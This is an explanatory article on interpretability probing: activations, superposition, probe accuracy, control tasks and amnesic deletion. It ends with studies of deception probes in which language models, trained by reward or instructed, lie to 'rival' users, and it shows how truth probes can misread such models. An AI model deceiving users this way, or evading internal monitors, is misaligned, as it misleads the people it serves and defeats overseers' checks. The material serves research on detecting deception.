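# Choosing What to Measure Inside a Neural Network: Targeted Probes and Broad Recording

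## What can be measured inside a neural network?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a text, into an output through a long chain of simple arithmetic. A training process adjusts the network's numerical settings, called weights, on data until the outputs are good. Between input and output, the network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study these internals to try to explain what networks do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists the field's goals, which include monitoring AI systems for internal signs of dangerous behaviour and predicting how they will act in untested situations.

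Researchers who study the inside of a network have to decide which activations to read and what to take them as evidence of. For example, a user gives a language model a note, "The key is in the drawer", and later asks where the key is. The model answers that it is in the safe. The contents of the note may have been lost during processing, or the correct location may have been present in the activations even though the model gave a false answer. The output is the same in both cases, so a researcher has to measure something inside the network to tell them apart.

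### Where activations arise

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; the note above makes about six. It then looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, and each layer reads from this running vector and adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector the residual stream and describes it as a channel that does no processing itself but lets all the layers communicate. It holds hundreds of numbers per token position in small models and can hold tens of thousands in large ones.

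Each layer has two parts. The first is attention, which moves information between positions using several heads that work in parallel. At the position of "drawer", a head computes a weight for that position and each earlier one, takes a weighted average of vectors derived from those positions, and adds the result to the residual stream at "drawer". The vector there can then carry information about the key as well as drawers.

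The second part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on one position at a time. It expands the residual-stream vector into a longer list, typically four times as long, applies a nonlinear function to the entries, and projects the result back down to the original size. The entries of the longer list are the MLP's neurons. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, slightly simplified, the whole layer comes to one line for each position:

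rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

Here rᵢ is the residual stream after layer i, aᵢ is what attention adds, mᵢ is what the MLP adds, and r₀ is the vector the model looked up at the start. The model converts the vector from the last layer into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and those scores determine the next word. When the model gives its false answer, "safe" has a higher score than "drawer".

Every quantity described here is an activation that a researcher could save: the residual stream at any layer, the output of any head, the weights a head gives to earlier positions, and the value of any neuron. Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized model that Meta released in 2024, has 458,752 MLP neurons. Each neuron has a separate value at each position, so six tokens produce about 2.75 million neuron activations.

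### Complete access, no labels

Researchers routinely record far more from artificial neural networks than neuroscientists can record from brains. Chris Olah, one of the founders of interpretability research, compares the two fields in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). A neuroscientist can record from a limited number of neurons, has limited control over which ones, and can show the animal or person only so many stimuli. In an artificial network, a researcher can record every neuron's response, without noise, to as many inputs as they like, and Olah describes recordings over millions of inputs as not unusual. The neurons stay the same between recordings, so the researcher can go back for anything the first one missed. The researcher also has the exact strength of every connection and can switch off any neuron, and colleagues elsewhere can study the identical network. All this requires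 access to the network's weights, which many commercial developers do not publish.

Even so, Olah considers separating correlation from causation one of the hardest problems in the work. A neuron that responds to pictures of dog heads may detect the whole head, an ear, or something unrelated that often appears alongside dogs. He adds that nobody knows all the functions a neuron might perform, so a researcher cannot simply list two or three hypotheses and run an experiment to decide between them.

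A year later, Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compared activations to the memory of a running program whose source code is lost. Someone reverse engineering the program can see every byte but has no variable names, and must work out how to divide the memory into variables before asking what any of them means. Similarly, a researcher could save all 2.75 million values for the note about the key, but no labels would show which ones relate to the drawer.

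### From neurons to directions

Some neurons each represent a single variable. In InceptionV1, a closely studied image classifier, some neurons detect curves and others detect cars. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity, and neurons with one clear meaning seem to be rare in large language models.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network can represent more features (roughly, properties of the input) than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in a small network with five features of differing importance and two dimensions to store them. When the features were usually all present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each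 pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

Storing more features than there are dimensions causes interference. When five features are stored in two dimensions as a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature of strength 1 also registers as cos 72° ≈ 0.31 along each neighbouring direction and as cos 144° ≈ −0.81 along the other two. A nonlinear step that sets negative values to zero removes the −0.81 but leaves the 0.31. If features rarely occur together, these remainders rarely add up to an error, and the extra storage is worth the interference. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n.

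On this picture, a concept corresponds to a direction, which is a particular weighted mix of many neurons or coordinates. The activation vector is a sum of such directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present, and a researcher estimates a feature's strength by measuring how far the vector extends along its direction. The residual stream gives a second reason to think in directions. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues pointed out that one could rotate the whole stream, and adjust the weights that read from and write to it, without changing anything the model does. Its individual coordinates therefore have no special status, unlike MLP neurons, which the nonlinear function acts on one at a time.

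Researchers have not settled how far the picture holds in real models. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what would carry over from their toy networks. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) write in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that most later work on superposition has kept to the same idealised case of rare, uncorrelated features. Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, because they can arise in other ways. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes three. In the simplest, features sit at right angles to each other but do not line up with the neurons. On Sharkey and colleagues' reading of the evidence, the claim that *all* concepts are directions is false for some models, though the weaker claim that some are has good support.

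Some researchers have also returned to measuring neurons. Arora and colleagues looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject ("the parents are", "the parent is"). Earlier comparisons had measured the MLP's output, after it projects its result back down. Measuring the neurons before that projection required about a hundred times fewer units to reproduce the behaviour. With a better method for scoring each neuron's contribution, around 200 neurons reproduced it almost completely, which is about as few as with the learned units meant to replace neurons. This does not show that each of those neurons has a single meaning, since a small group can produce a behaviour even if every neuron in it also contributes to others.

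### Decodable, used, believed

Suppose a researcher finds a direction that tracks the location of the key. The researcher might draw any of three conclusions, and each needs different evidence.

The weakest is that the location is decodable: some reader can recover it from the activations. The usual reader is a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a label from activations. Researchers often grade probes by AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Take a probe that is supposed to flag answers that contradict the note, and four answers to test it on. Two are false and get scores of 0.9 and 0.4. Two are true and get 0.6 and 0.2. That makes four pairs of one false and one true answer:

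| Score of false answer | Score of true answer | Correct order? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | yes |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | yes |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | no |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | yes |

Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. A tie would count as half. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, which makes it convenient for comparing probes, but it doesn't show how accuracy depends on the cut-off, which anyone using the probe would have to pick. Flagging everything above 0.5 would catch one false answer, miss the other and wrongly flag a true one, for an accuracy of 50%. A cut-off of 0.3 would get three out of four right.

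A stronger conclusion is that the model uses the information, meaning that the information has a causal effect on what the model computes or outputs. Testing this requires an intervention, such as replacing the activations that carry the location with those from a run in which the note put the key in the safe. If the model stops answering "safe", the location in the note influenced its false answer. If nothing changes, the test gives no evidence that the model uses the location, however well the probe scored.

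Neuroscientists have also found that information can be decodable from a system without being used by it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite work on human vision in which an object's category could be decoded across broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised the object. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, found something similar in tiny transformers trained to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes could recover how deeply nested each position was, which the task seems to require, but deleting the directions that encoded depth had almost no effect on accuracy. Blocking attention from each closing bracket to its matching opening bracket reduced accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage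 points, compared with about one point for blocking a random link. Further tests suggested that the depth directions do help determine where attention goes, so they are better described as unnecessary than as unused. The evidence is also limited to two-layer models with one attention head per layer, on a task that a single well-placed attention link can solve.

Parts of a network can also affect its answer even when probes find little trace of the relevant information there. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in vision transformers that count objects, changing the middle-layer positions covering the objects flipped the answer, although probes found little trace of the count in them. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from those positions, but they no longer affected the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026)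 breaks a truth probe on language models down into smaller features and finds that the features most closely aligned with the probe need not be the ones that drive the model's behaviour.

Neither a good probe nor a successful intervention is enough to support the strongest conclusion, that the model *believes* the key is in the drawer or intends to mislead the user about it. The activations might encode what the note says without encoding it as true, much as a reader can keep track of where a key is in a novel. *Are language models rational?* (2024), a philosophical paper, says that imagining and believing both represent the world, but only a belief has to be true to be correct. Herrmann and Levinstein, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), argue that a probe's accuracy is not sufficient evidence of belief and ask for coherence as well. A state that marks "the key is in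 the drawer" as true should mark "the drawer is empty" as false. They note that coherence comes in degrees, in people as well as in models.

Researchers can also infer belief from a model's answers. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test meant to separate lying from being wrong, counts a model as holding a belief when its answers to related questions agree. Larger models passed these consistency checks more often, though the paper notes that the idea of beliefs in language models is still debated. Intention is harder to measure than belief. A model whose answers consistently indicate that the key is in the drawer might still say "safe" because the user had proposed a guessing game, in which case the false answer deceives nobody.

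### Two decisions

A researcher faced with millions of unlabelled numbers must decide how much to record and whether to name a concept in advance. The recording could be a single vector from one layer, for example, or the activations of whole layers over a large collection of text. Sharkey and colleagues divide the field's methods by the second decision. Some researchers start with a concept and look for the part of the network that corresponds to it, while others break the network into parts and then ask what each part does.

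A probe makes a narrow measurement, since the researcher picks a concept in advance and usually reads one vector per example. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another and measures the change in output. It also targets parts and a contrast chosen in advance, but it tests whether the model uses the information, while a probe tests whether the information can be decoded. A sparse autoencoder takes a broad approach, using a second network that learns to reconstruct many recorded activations, each from a few active units. Researchers work out afterwards what, if anything, each unit stands for.

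The case for leaving the concept open is that networks do not always solve problems the way people do. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small transformer that learned to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock. A person would add and carry, but the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect. A probe for carrying would have tested for a step the network did not use.

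The two decisions can also be made independently. A researcher may record every layer and then train a probe for the same named concept at each one, or take a small set of activations and search it for patterns with no concept in mind. In the missing key example, the first approach could show at which layers a probe can recover the word "drawer". The second might reveal a difference between true and false answers that nobody had thought to look for, and the researcher would then have to find out what it was.

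## What does a probe's accuracy show?

Researchers began using probes widely in the late 2010s to look for grammar inside language models, and much of the debate about what a probe's score means dates from 2019 and 2020. The models of that time, such as ELMo and BERT, were tiny by today's standards, but researchers still use the checks from the debate on current models.

### Training a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model has kept track of the key's location in the earlier example. They write several hundred notes, half of which put the key in the drawer and half in the safe, and follow each with a question asking where it is. They run the model on every text and save one activation vector, h, from a chosen layer and token position. The position matters because a probe at the word "drawer" only has to recognise the word, while a probe at the last token of the question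 can succeed only if the model has carried forward some information about the location.

The researcher then fits a classifier to most of the examples and keeps the rest for testing. The usual choice is logistic regression:

p(drawer | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h, and w·h means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Training adjusts w and the constant b to give the correct labels as high a probability as possible. A simpler method takes the average activation for each label and subtracts one from the other:

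w = μ(drawer) − μ(safe)

If activations had only two entries and averaged (3, 1) for drawer notes and (1, 1) for safe notes, w would be (2, 0). A new activation of (2.6, 5) would then score 5.2. The two averages score 6 and 2, and 5.2 is above their halfway point of 4, so the probe would label the activation "drawer".

Logistic regression can use the way entries vary together. The difference of means ignores this, but it needs no training. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, point out that it also works better when classes are unequal in size, though a few extreme examples can distort an average.

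Finally, the researcher tests the probe on the examples it has not seen and compares its score with the accuracy of always guessing the more common label, which here would be right half the time.

### Control tasks

Suppose the probe gets 97% right. The activations may encode the location in a form that almost any probe could decode. Or they may contain only simpler information, such as which words appeared where, and the probe may have learned to work out the location from that. A flexible enough probe with enough training examples can learn almost any task from activations that preserve the input.

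*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can do by itself. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, a 2018 language model, using about 40,000 English sentences and 45 tags. They then trained the same probes on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary had a fixed random tag. Every "cat" might be tagged as a preposition, for example. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

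| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All four probes do equally well on the real tags. But those with 1,000 hidden units can learn an arbitrary word list nearly as well as the real tags, so their 97% accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units reduced accuracy by almost nothing and made the probe far more selective. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, mostly did not help.

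Simple probes can also miss information. When Hewitt and Liang trained probes to identify which other word each word in a sentence depends on, a probe with one hidden layer reached 92.3% accuracy and the nearest equivalent of a linear probe reached 89.0%. Some of that gap may be real information that a linear probe can't extract, but it is hard to be sure because the more accurate probe scored even higher, 93.0%, on the control version of the task.

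*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the baseline for probe accuracy, but selectivity depends heavily on how a researcher builds the control. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) tracks when various properties become decodable as two small language models train. The control scores hardly changed during training, so selectivity mostly followed the ordinary probe score. On tasks about short word sequences, none of the test sequences had appeared in the probe's training data. The control probe therefore did worse than guessing the average, which made selectivity higher than the real probe's own score. On two measures of sentence structure, selectivity rose steadily but stayed negative. A reader who saw only the selectivity figures could easily misread both results.

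The survey also takes high selectivity to mean that the activations encode the target, which goes too far because random labels test only for memorisation. A probe can pass that test while tracking something that merely coincides with the target in the data. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model saw test questions during training, therefore asks researchers to compare the probe with both a random-label probe and the best classifier they can build from surface differences between the two sets of questions.

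### How much information is there to find?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) raised a more radical objection in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They argued that if probing is meant to measure how much information activations hold about a label, the answer is known before anyone trains a probe.

Their argument uses mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a label T and activations R, it is:

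I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label T before the activations R are known, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference, I(T; R), is the information the activations carry about the label. The network computes R only from the sentence S, and processing cannot add information about T, so I(T; R) can be no larger than I(T; S). If every sentence also produces different activations, which is almost certain when they are long lists of precise numbers, then S can in principle be recovered from R, and the activations hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. On this view, a perfect probe would teach researchers about English but nothing about the model.

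Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can get, because any probe gives only a lower bound on the information about the label in the activations, and a better probe gives a tighter one. They dismissed the question of whether the activations encode the label or the probe has learned the task, since the two don't differ in terms of information. They also objected to control tasks because the ideal solution to one is a lookup table. Choosing probes for selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorising, though learning a language involves a lot of memorising.

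*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a representation cannot contain the answers to a random task, so that only the probe can be responsible for them. Its probe, which used a language model's own prompting ability, scored 74.48% on random tags, less than 20 points below its score on real ones. By the usual interpretation, that gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

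The information argument is sound, but it assumes a perfect probe. An encrypted copy of a book holds the same information as the original but is harder to read. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector whatever its context. In theory, BERT's activations can't hold less information about parts of speech than fastText's vectors, because they also identify the word. Yet in six of eleven languages the estimate for BERT was lower, by as much as 4.2% of the total uncertainty in Turkish. They attributed this to the difficulty of learning from limited data, and urged researchers to define *ease of extraction* properly.

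Ease of recovery also matters because a network's later layers, like a probe, can do only limited computation. Information that takes an elaborate calculation to recover may be of little use to them.

### Counting the effort

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) presents one way to measure how easily information can be extracted from activations. In its setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit when p is 50% and about 0.015 bits when p is 99%.

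Bob doesn't have a trained probe at the start, so the cost must include getting one. In the version that is easier to run, Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels with no help from a probe. Both then train the same probe on those labels and use it to send the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and carry on until the data run out. The total is:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1)

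Here t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the correct labels in the next one. If a pattern is easy to learn, the probe predicts well after only a few blocks and the total is short. A second version directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights, and it gave similar results.

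Voita and Titov reran Hewitt and Liang's test with the large two-layer probe. At ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context, the real tags had a code length of 173,000 bits and the random tags 302,000, even though the probe scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones. Accuracy alone would wrongly suggest that ELMo encodes the random tags better. One layer up, the code lengths were 96,000 and 515,000 bits. Of ten probe designs tested at the lowest layer, eight were more accurate on the random tags, but all ten gave the real tags a shorter code. The accuracy ranking of the two upper layers also changed with the random seed, while their code lengths stayed well apart.

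Recent work on larger models mostly addresses the same problem by comparing a linear probe with a more flexible one. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) subtracts the selectivity of a linear probe from that of a nonlinear one and treats a negative result as a sign that the extra flexibility has picked up noise. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), a study of small models trained on artificial sequence tasks, switching to a nonlinear probe raised one transformer's score from 0.961 to 0.969 and lowered the scores of other models. Without a control task, *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) would have wrongly counted most of the cases in which its nonlinear probe learned something from the training data as information encoded by the model. These results favour starting with a linear probe and reporting a flexible one beside it, each with its own control.

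### Choosing the label

A linear probe can also fail because the researcher has described the target in the wrong terms. One example is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on 64 squares and flip each other's pieces. Kenneth Li and colleagues, who built the model in 2022, trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified more than 20% of squares at every layer, while nonlinear probes had an error as low as 1.7%. The model seemed to encode the board in a form that linear probes could not read.

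In 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg relabeled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). With these labels, linear probes were right on more than 99% of squares in the later layers.

The difference comes from how the two sets of labels are related. If m is +1 for a disc that is mine and −1 for one that is yours, and t is +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is, then the disc's colour is m × t, with +1 for black. A linear probe can only add up weighted values, and no weighted sum of m and t gives their product, but a nonlinear probe can compute it. Both sets of labels describe the same board, and anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert between them. But the rule for a legal move is the same for both players when stated in terms of "mine" and "yours", which makes those labels more natural for predicting moves.

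A failed linear probe shows only that the label, as the researcher defined it, was not linearly decodable from the activations they probed. The model may still represent a very similar concept that fits a different definition.

### Choosing where to read

A probe's accuracy can depend as much on where it reads activations as on which label it predicts. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) probed five versions of a model that processes images and text, to test whether a probe could predict from the model's activations which of four answers it would give. At one token position, the probe beat its random-label control by more than 25 percentage points in all five versions. At another, where the model feeds its own internal vectors back in as input, the margin was below 10 points in every version.

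Reading from many positions creates a further problem, because position alone can predict the label. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to separate successful from unsuccessful states along a model's written reasoning. Success rates differed between positions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting only a state's position. The paper trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but removed any other link between states and labels. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

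Layers are hard to compare for a similar reason. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first contextual layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was lower (26.0 against 31.4). They suggested that the identity of each word is easier to read from the first layer, and that knowing the word makes its part of speech much easier to guess. If so, the layer with the higher probe accuracy need not be the one that represents parts of speech better.

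### Information the model does not need

Even an accurate, selective probe at a sensible layer does not show whether the model uses the information the probe reads. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this by training networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help to tell the answers apart. A probe could still read tense from the resulting network with 82.79% accuracy, compared with 82.93% for a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data.

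Much of this accuracy came from the word vectors the networks started with, which other researchers had trained on large amounts of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, probe accuracy fell to around 63%. That was still above chance, and it was about the same whether or not the training data varied in tense.

They then built an artificial task so that they would know what information the network needed. The network had to determine whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. The researchers inserted a *c* at a random later point in half the strings, where it did not affect the answer. A probe could still detect the *c* with accuracy well above chance. Networks with smaller internal vectors kept less of this irrelevant information, which suggests that spare capacity partly explains why it was kept. All these networks used older,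 simpler designs than transformers.

### Removing what the probe found

To find out whether a model uses some information, a researcher can delete it and see what changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with the probe's own direction. If a linear probe reads the label along w, the following step removes everything the activation has along that direction:

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

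This is a projection. In the two-number example above, where w was (2, 0), it turns (2.6, 5) into (0, 5). Every activation then scores zero on the probe, so the probe can no longer distinguish drawer from safe. A new probe may still predict the label from another direction, so Elazar and colleagues trained another, removed its direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe could predict the label more accurately than always guessing the most common one.

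Deleting many directions can damage a model regardless of what information they contained. As a control, the researchers removed an equal number of random directions. They applied both procedures to the final layer of BERT, a 2018 language model that correctly predicted about 94% of words before any directions were removed.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Most common label (%) | Directions removed | Words predicted after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
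|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The probes identified where phrases start and end far better than chance, yet removing that information did no damage. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage done by removal. Six is a small sample for a correlation, but the phrase-boundary result alone shows that high probe accuracy does not guarantee that removing the information will do damage.

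The result depended on BERT's input including the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid that word, as in BERT's training, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about a point. They also removed coarse parts of speech at each layer in turn. With the word hidden, this did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could detect parts of speech accurately only near the end of the network. A researcher who picked the layer with the best probe score would have overlooked layer 3.

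The result in the top row of the table is doubtful because the procedure removed 738 directions from BERT's vectors, which have only 768 entries. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties they tested, so the original method gave no evidence that BERT used either of those two. They then tried two more careful methods, mean projection and LEACE. Mean projection removes one direction per class, the difference between that class's average and the average of all the others. LEACE is more elaborate and mathematically guarantees that no linear trace of the property remains.

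Deleting grammatical relations by removing 41 directions instead of 779 lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 79.5% with mean projection and to 86.8% with LEACE. Removing 41 random directions left accuracy at about 94%. Both methods passed this random-direction check on all three properties. BERT does seem to rely on grammatical relations, but deleting them lowers accuracy by roughly 7 to 15 points, compared with 87 in the original experiment. Most of the original drop probably came from removing other information along with the grammatical relations.

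Even a cleaner deletion has limits. The deleted direction may also carry properties correlated with the target. Elazar and colleagues tried to check for this by giving the damaged model the correct labels and retraining its final step. Performance mostly recovered, but extra labels can also help a model compensate for unrelated damage. The method also deletes only linearly encoded information. When they removed coarse part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points of accuracy. Later layers can evidently rebuild much of what a researcher deletes, so an unchanged output does not prove that the model did not use the information.

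## How can an accurate probe track the wrong thing?

A probe can beat its control task and score perfectly on held-out examples while measuring something other than its target. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to read where a key is, using only conversations in which the model answers truthfully. Whenever the key is in the drawer, the model is also about to answer "drawer". The key's location and the model's answer give the same labels, so training would produce the same probe whichever one the researcher meant to measure. Testing on held-out conversations of the same kind wouldn't show which one the probe tracks. The labels differ only when the model answers falsely, which is when someone looking for lies would rely on the probe.

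### The ally and rival game

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a small game around this ambiguity. A language model receives a secret bit in its prompt, such as an access flag set to 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite value. It answers with one of two letters, and the code linking letters to values changes on every trial. If K stands for 1 and L for 0, Jayabahu's four labels for a matched pair of trials are:

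| Label | What it records | Ally trial | Rival trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | the secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| Action | the value the rules tell the model to give | 1 | 0 |
| Token | whether the letter for that value comes first (0) or second (1) in the alphabet | 0 (K) | 1 (L) |
| Emitted | the value the model actually gives | depends on the model | depends on the model |

The changing code separates token from action, so a probe can't score well just by predicting the next letter. But truth and action still match on every ally trial, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing, so training a probe on ally trials to predict the truth produces the same probe as training it to predict the action.

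On rival trials, truth and action are opposites. Switching from one label to the other therefore makes every correctly ranked pair incorrect and every incorrectly ranked pair correct. For any probe trained on ally trials and tested on rival trials, this means:

AUROC for truth + AUROC for action = 1

A probe that scores 0.006 as a truth detector therefore scores 0.994 as a detector of the prescribed answer. A researcher who saw only the 0.006 score might conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

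Jayabahu got that 0.006 from Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. The model had been trained with reinforcement learning to play the game, with a reward of 1 for telling an ally the truth and 1.5 for lying to a rival. By the end of training, it lied on every rival trial in the evaluation. Jayabahu then trained some probes on ally trials only and others on a mix of ally and rival trials, always with the true bit as the label. Both kinds were tested at the final layer on the same held-out rival trials, using three separately trained copies of the model. The ally-only probes averaged 0.006 across the three copies, while the mixed probes scored 1.000 on each, so the bit was still perfectly decodable.

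Other models gave a similar contrast, with two exceptions:

| Model | Rival trials answered falsely (%) | Ally-fitted probe | Mixed-fitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, trained by reward | 100 | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained by reward | 100 | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed to deceive | 93.7 | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed to deceive | 79.7 | 0.015 | 1.000 |
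| Llama 3.1 8B, same answer to every rival | 46.5 | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, same answer to every rival | 53.5 | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The two exceptions had learned to give every rival the same value regardless of the bit, so about half their answers were false. Their ally-fitted probes still ranked most rival trials correctly. So perfect aliasing doesn't always make a probe fail on rival trials, but it means the researcher can't tell from the training data whether the probe will fail. The result also depends on the layer, since every ally-fitted probe in the table that ended below chance had ranked rival trials perfectly at some earlier layer.

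The mixed-fitted probe has to match the action for allies and the opposite of the action for rivals, so it is not simply the ally-fitted probe with its sign reversed. As with the disc colours in Othello-GPT, no weighted sum of the action and the user's role can do this, so the probe must use something else in the activations.

The prompt states the bit, so the probe may be reading a copy that the model has carried forward rather than a belief about the flag. Jayabahu tested this with a version in which the model had to work out the bit. For example, the prompt might report 74 items in one queue and 21 in another, and say that the bit is 1 if the first queue holds fewer. A mixed-fitted probe on Gemma-2-9B stayed at chance through layer 16 and later reached 1.000, compared with layer 4 for a stated bit. This is evidence against simple copying. But in a repeat of this experiment, the model lied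 on only about 55% of rival trials and answered allies correctly on only 73%. Three attempts to train a model by reward to deceive rivals about an inferred bit failed, so nobody knows whether such a model would show the contrast between 0.006 and 1.000.

Mixed fitting also used more examples than ally fitting (700 versus about 350), and Jayabahu did not run a version with equal numbers. The result shows that the bit can be decoded, but not how much of the improvement came from making the labels disagree rather than from the extra examples. It also doesn't show that the model uses the direction the probe found. Adding that direction to the activations of the reward-trained Gemma made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful at the strengths tested.

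### When labels agree most of the time

Outside a game like this, two labels may agree often without agreeing always. Some deception probes, for example, learn to distinguish prompts that ask for honesty from prompts that ask for deception. The label is then "the instruction was deceptive", while the intended target may be "the model lied". If half the prompts are of each type, and every deceptive prompt really calls for a lie, Jayabahu shows that the labels agree at the rate:

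γ = ½ [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

Here d_honest is how often the model lies when told to be honest, and d_deceptive is how often it lies when told to deceive. Llama 3.1 8B lied 11.8% of the time under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, so the labels agreed on about 78.5% of trials. Gemma-2-9B followed both instructions every time, so the labels agreed on every trial.

Only a model's disobedient answers can show which label a probe follows, so a more obedient model requires more trials. To get at least 25 trials on which the labels disagree, a researcher needs about 500 trials if the labels agree 95% of the time and about 2,500 if they agree 99% of the time. If the labels always agree, no number of trials is enough. Researchers can calculate γ using only a record of how often the model lied, without access to its activations, so they could report it for any probe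 trained in this way.

### Refitted and frozen probes

Perfect aliasing also makes it risky to compare probes across conditions. To test whether a new prompt has changed how a model represents the truth, a researcher might train a separate probe under each prompt and compare the scores. A difference could come from the activations or from the change of probe.

Jayabahu tested this by giving Llama 3.1 8B an instruction about rivals in 15 different wordings, ranging from a hint that revealing the value might be unwise to a demand to lie every time. The model's weights stayed the same. Jayabahu trained a probe on ally trials under one wording, then froze it and used it to score the other 14 without retraining. Jayabahu also trained a separate probe for each of those 14.

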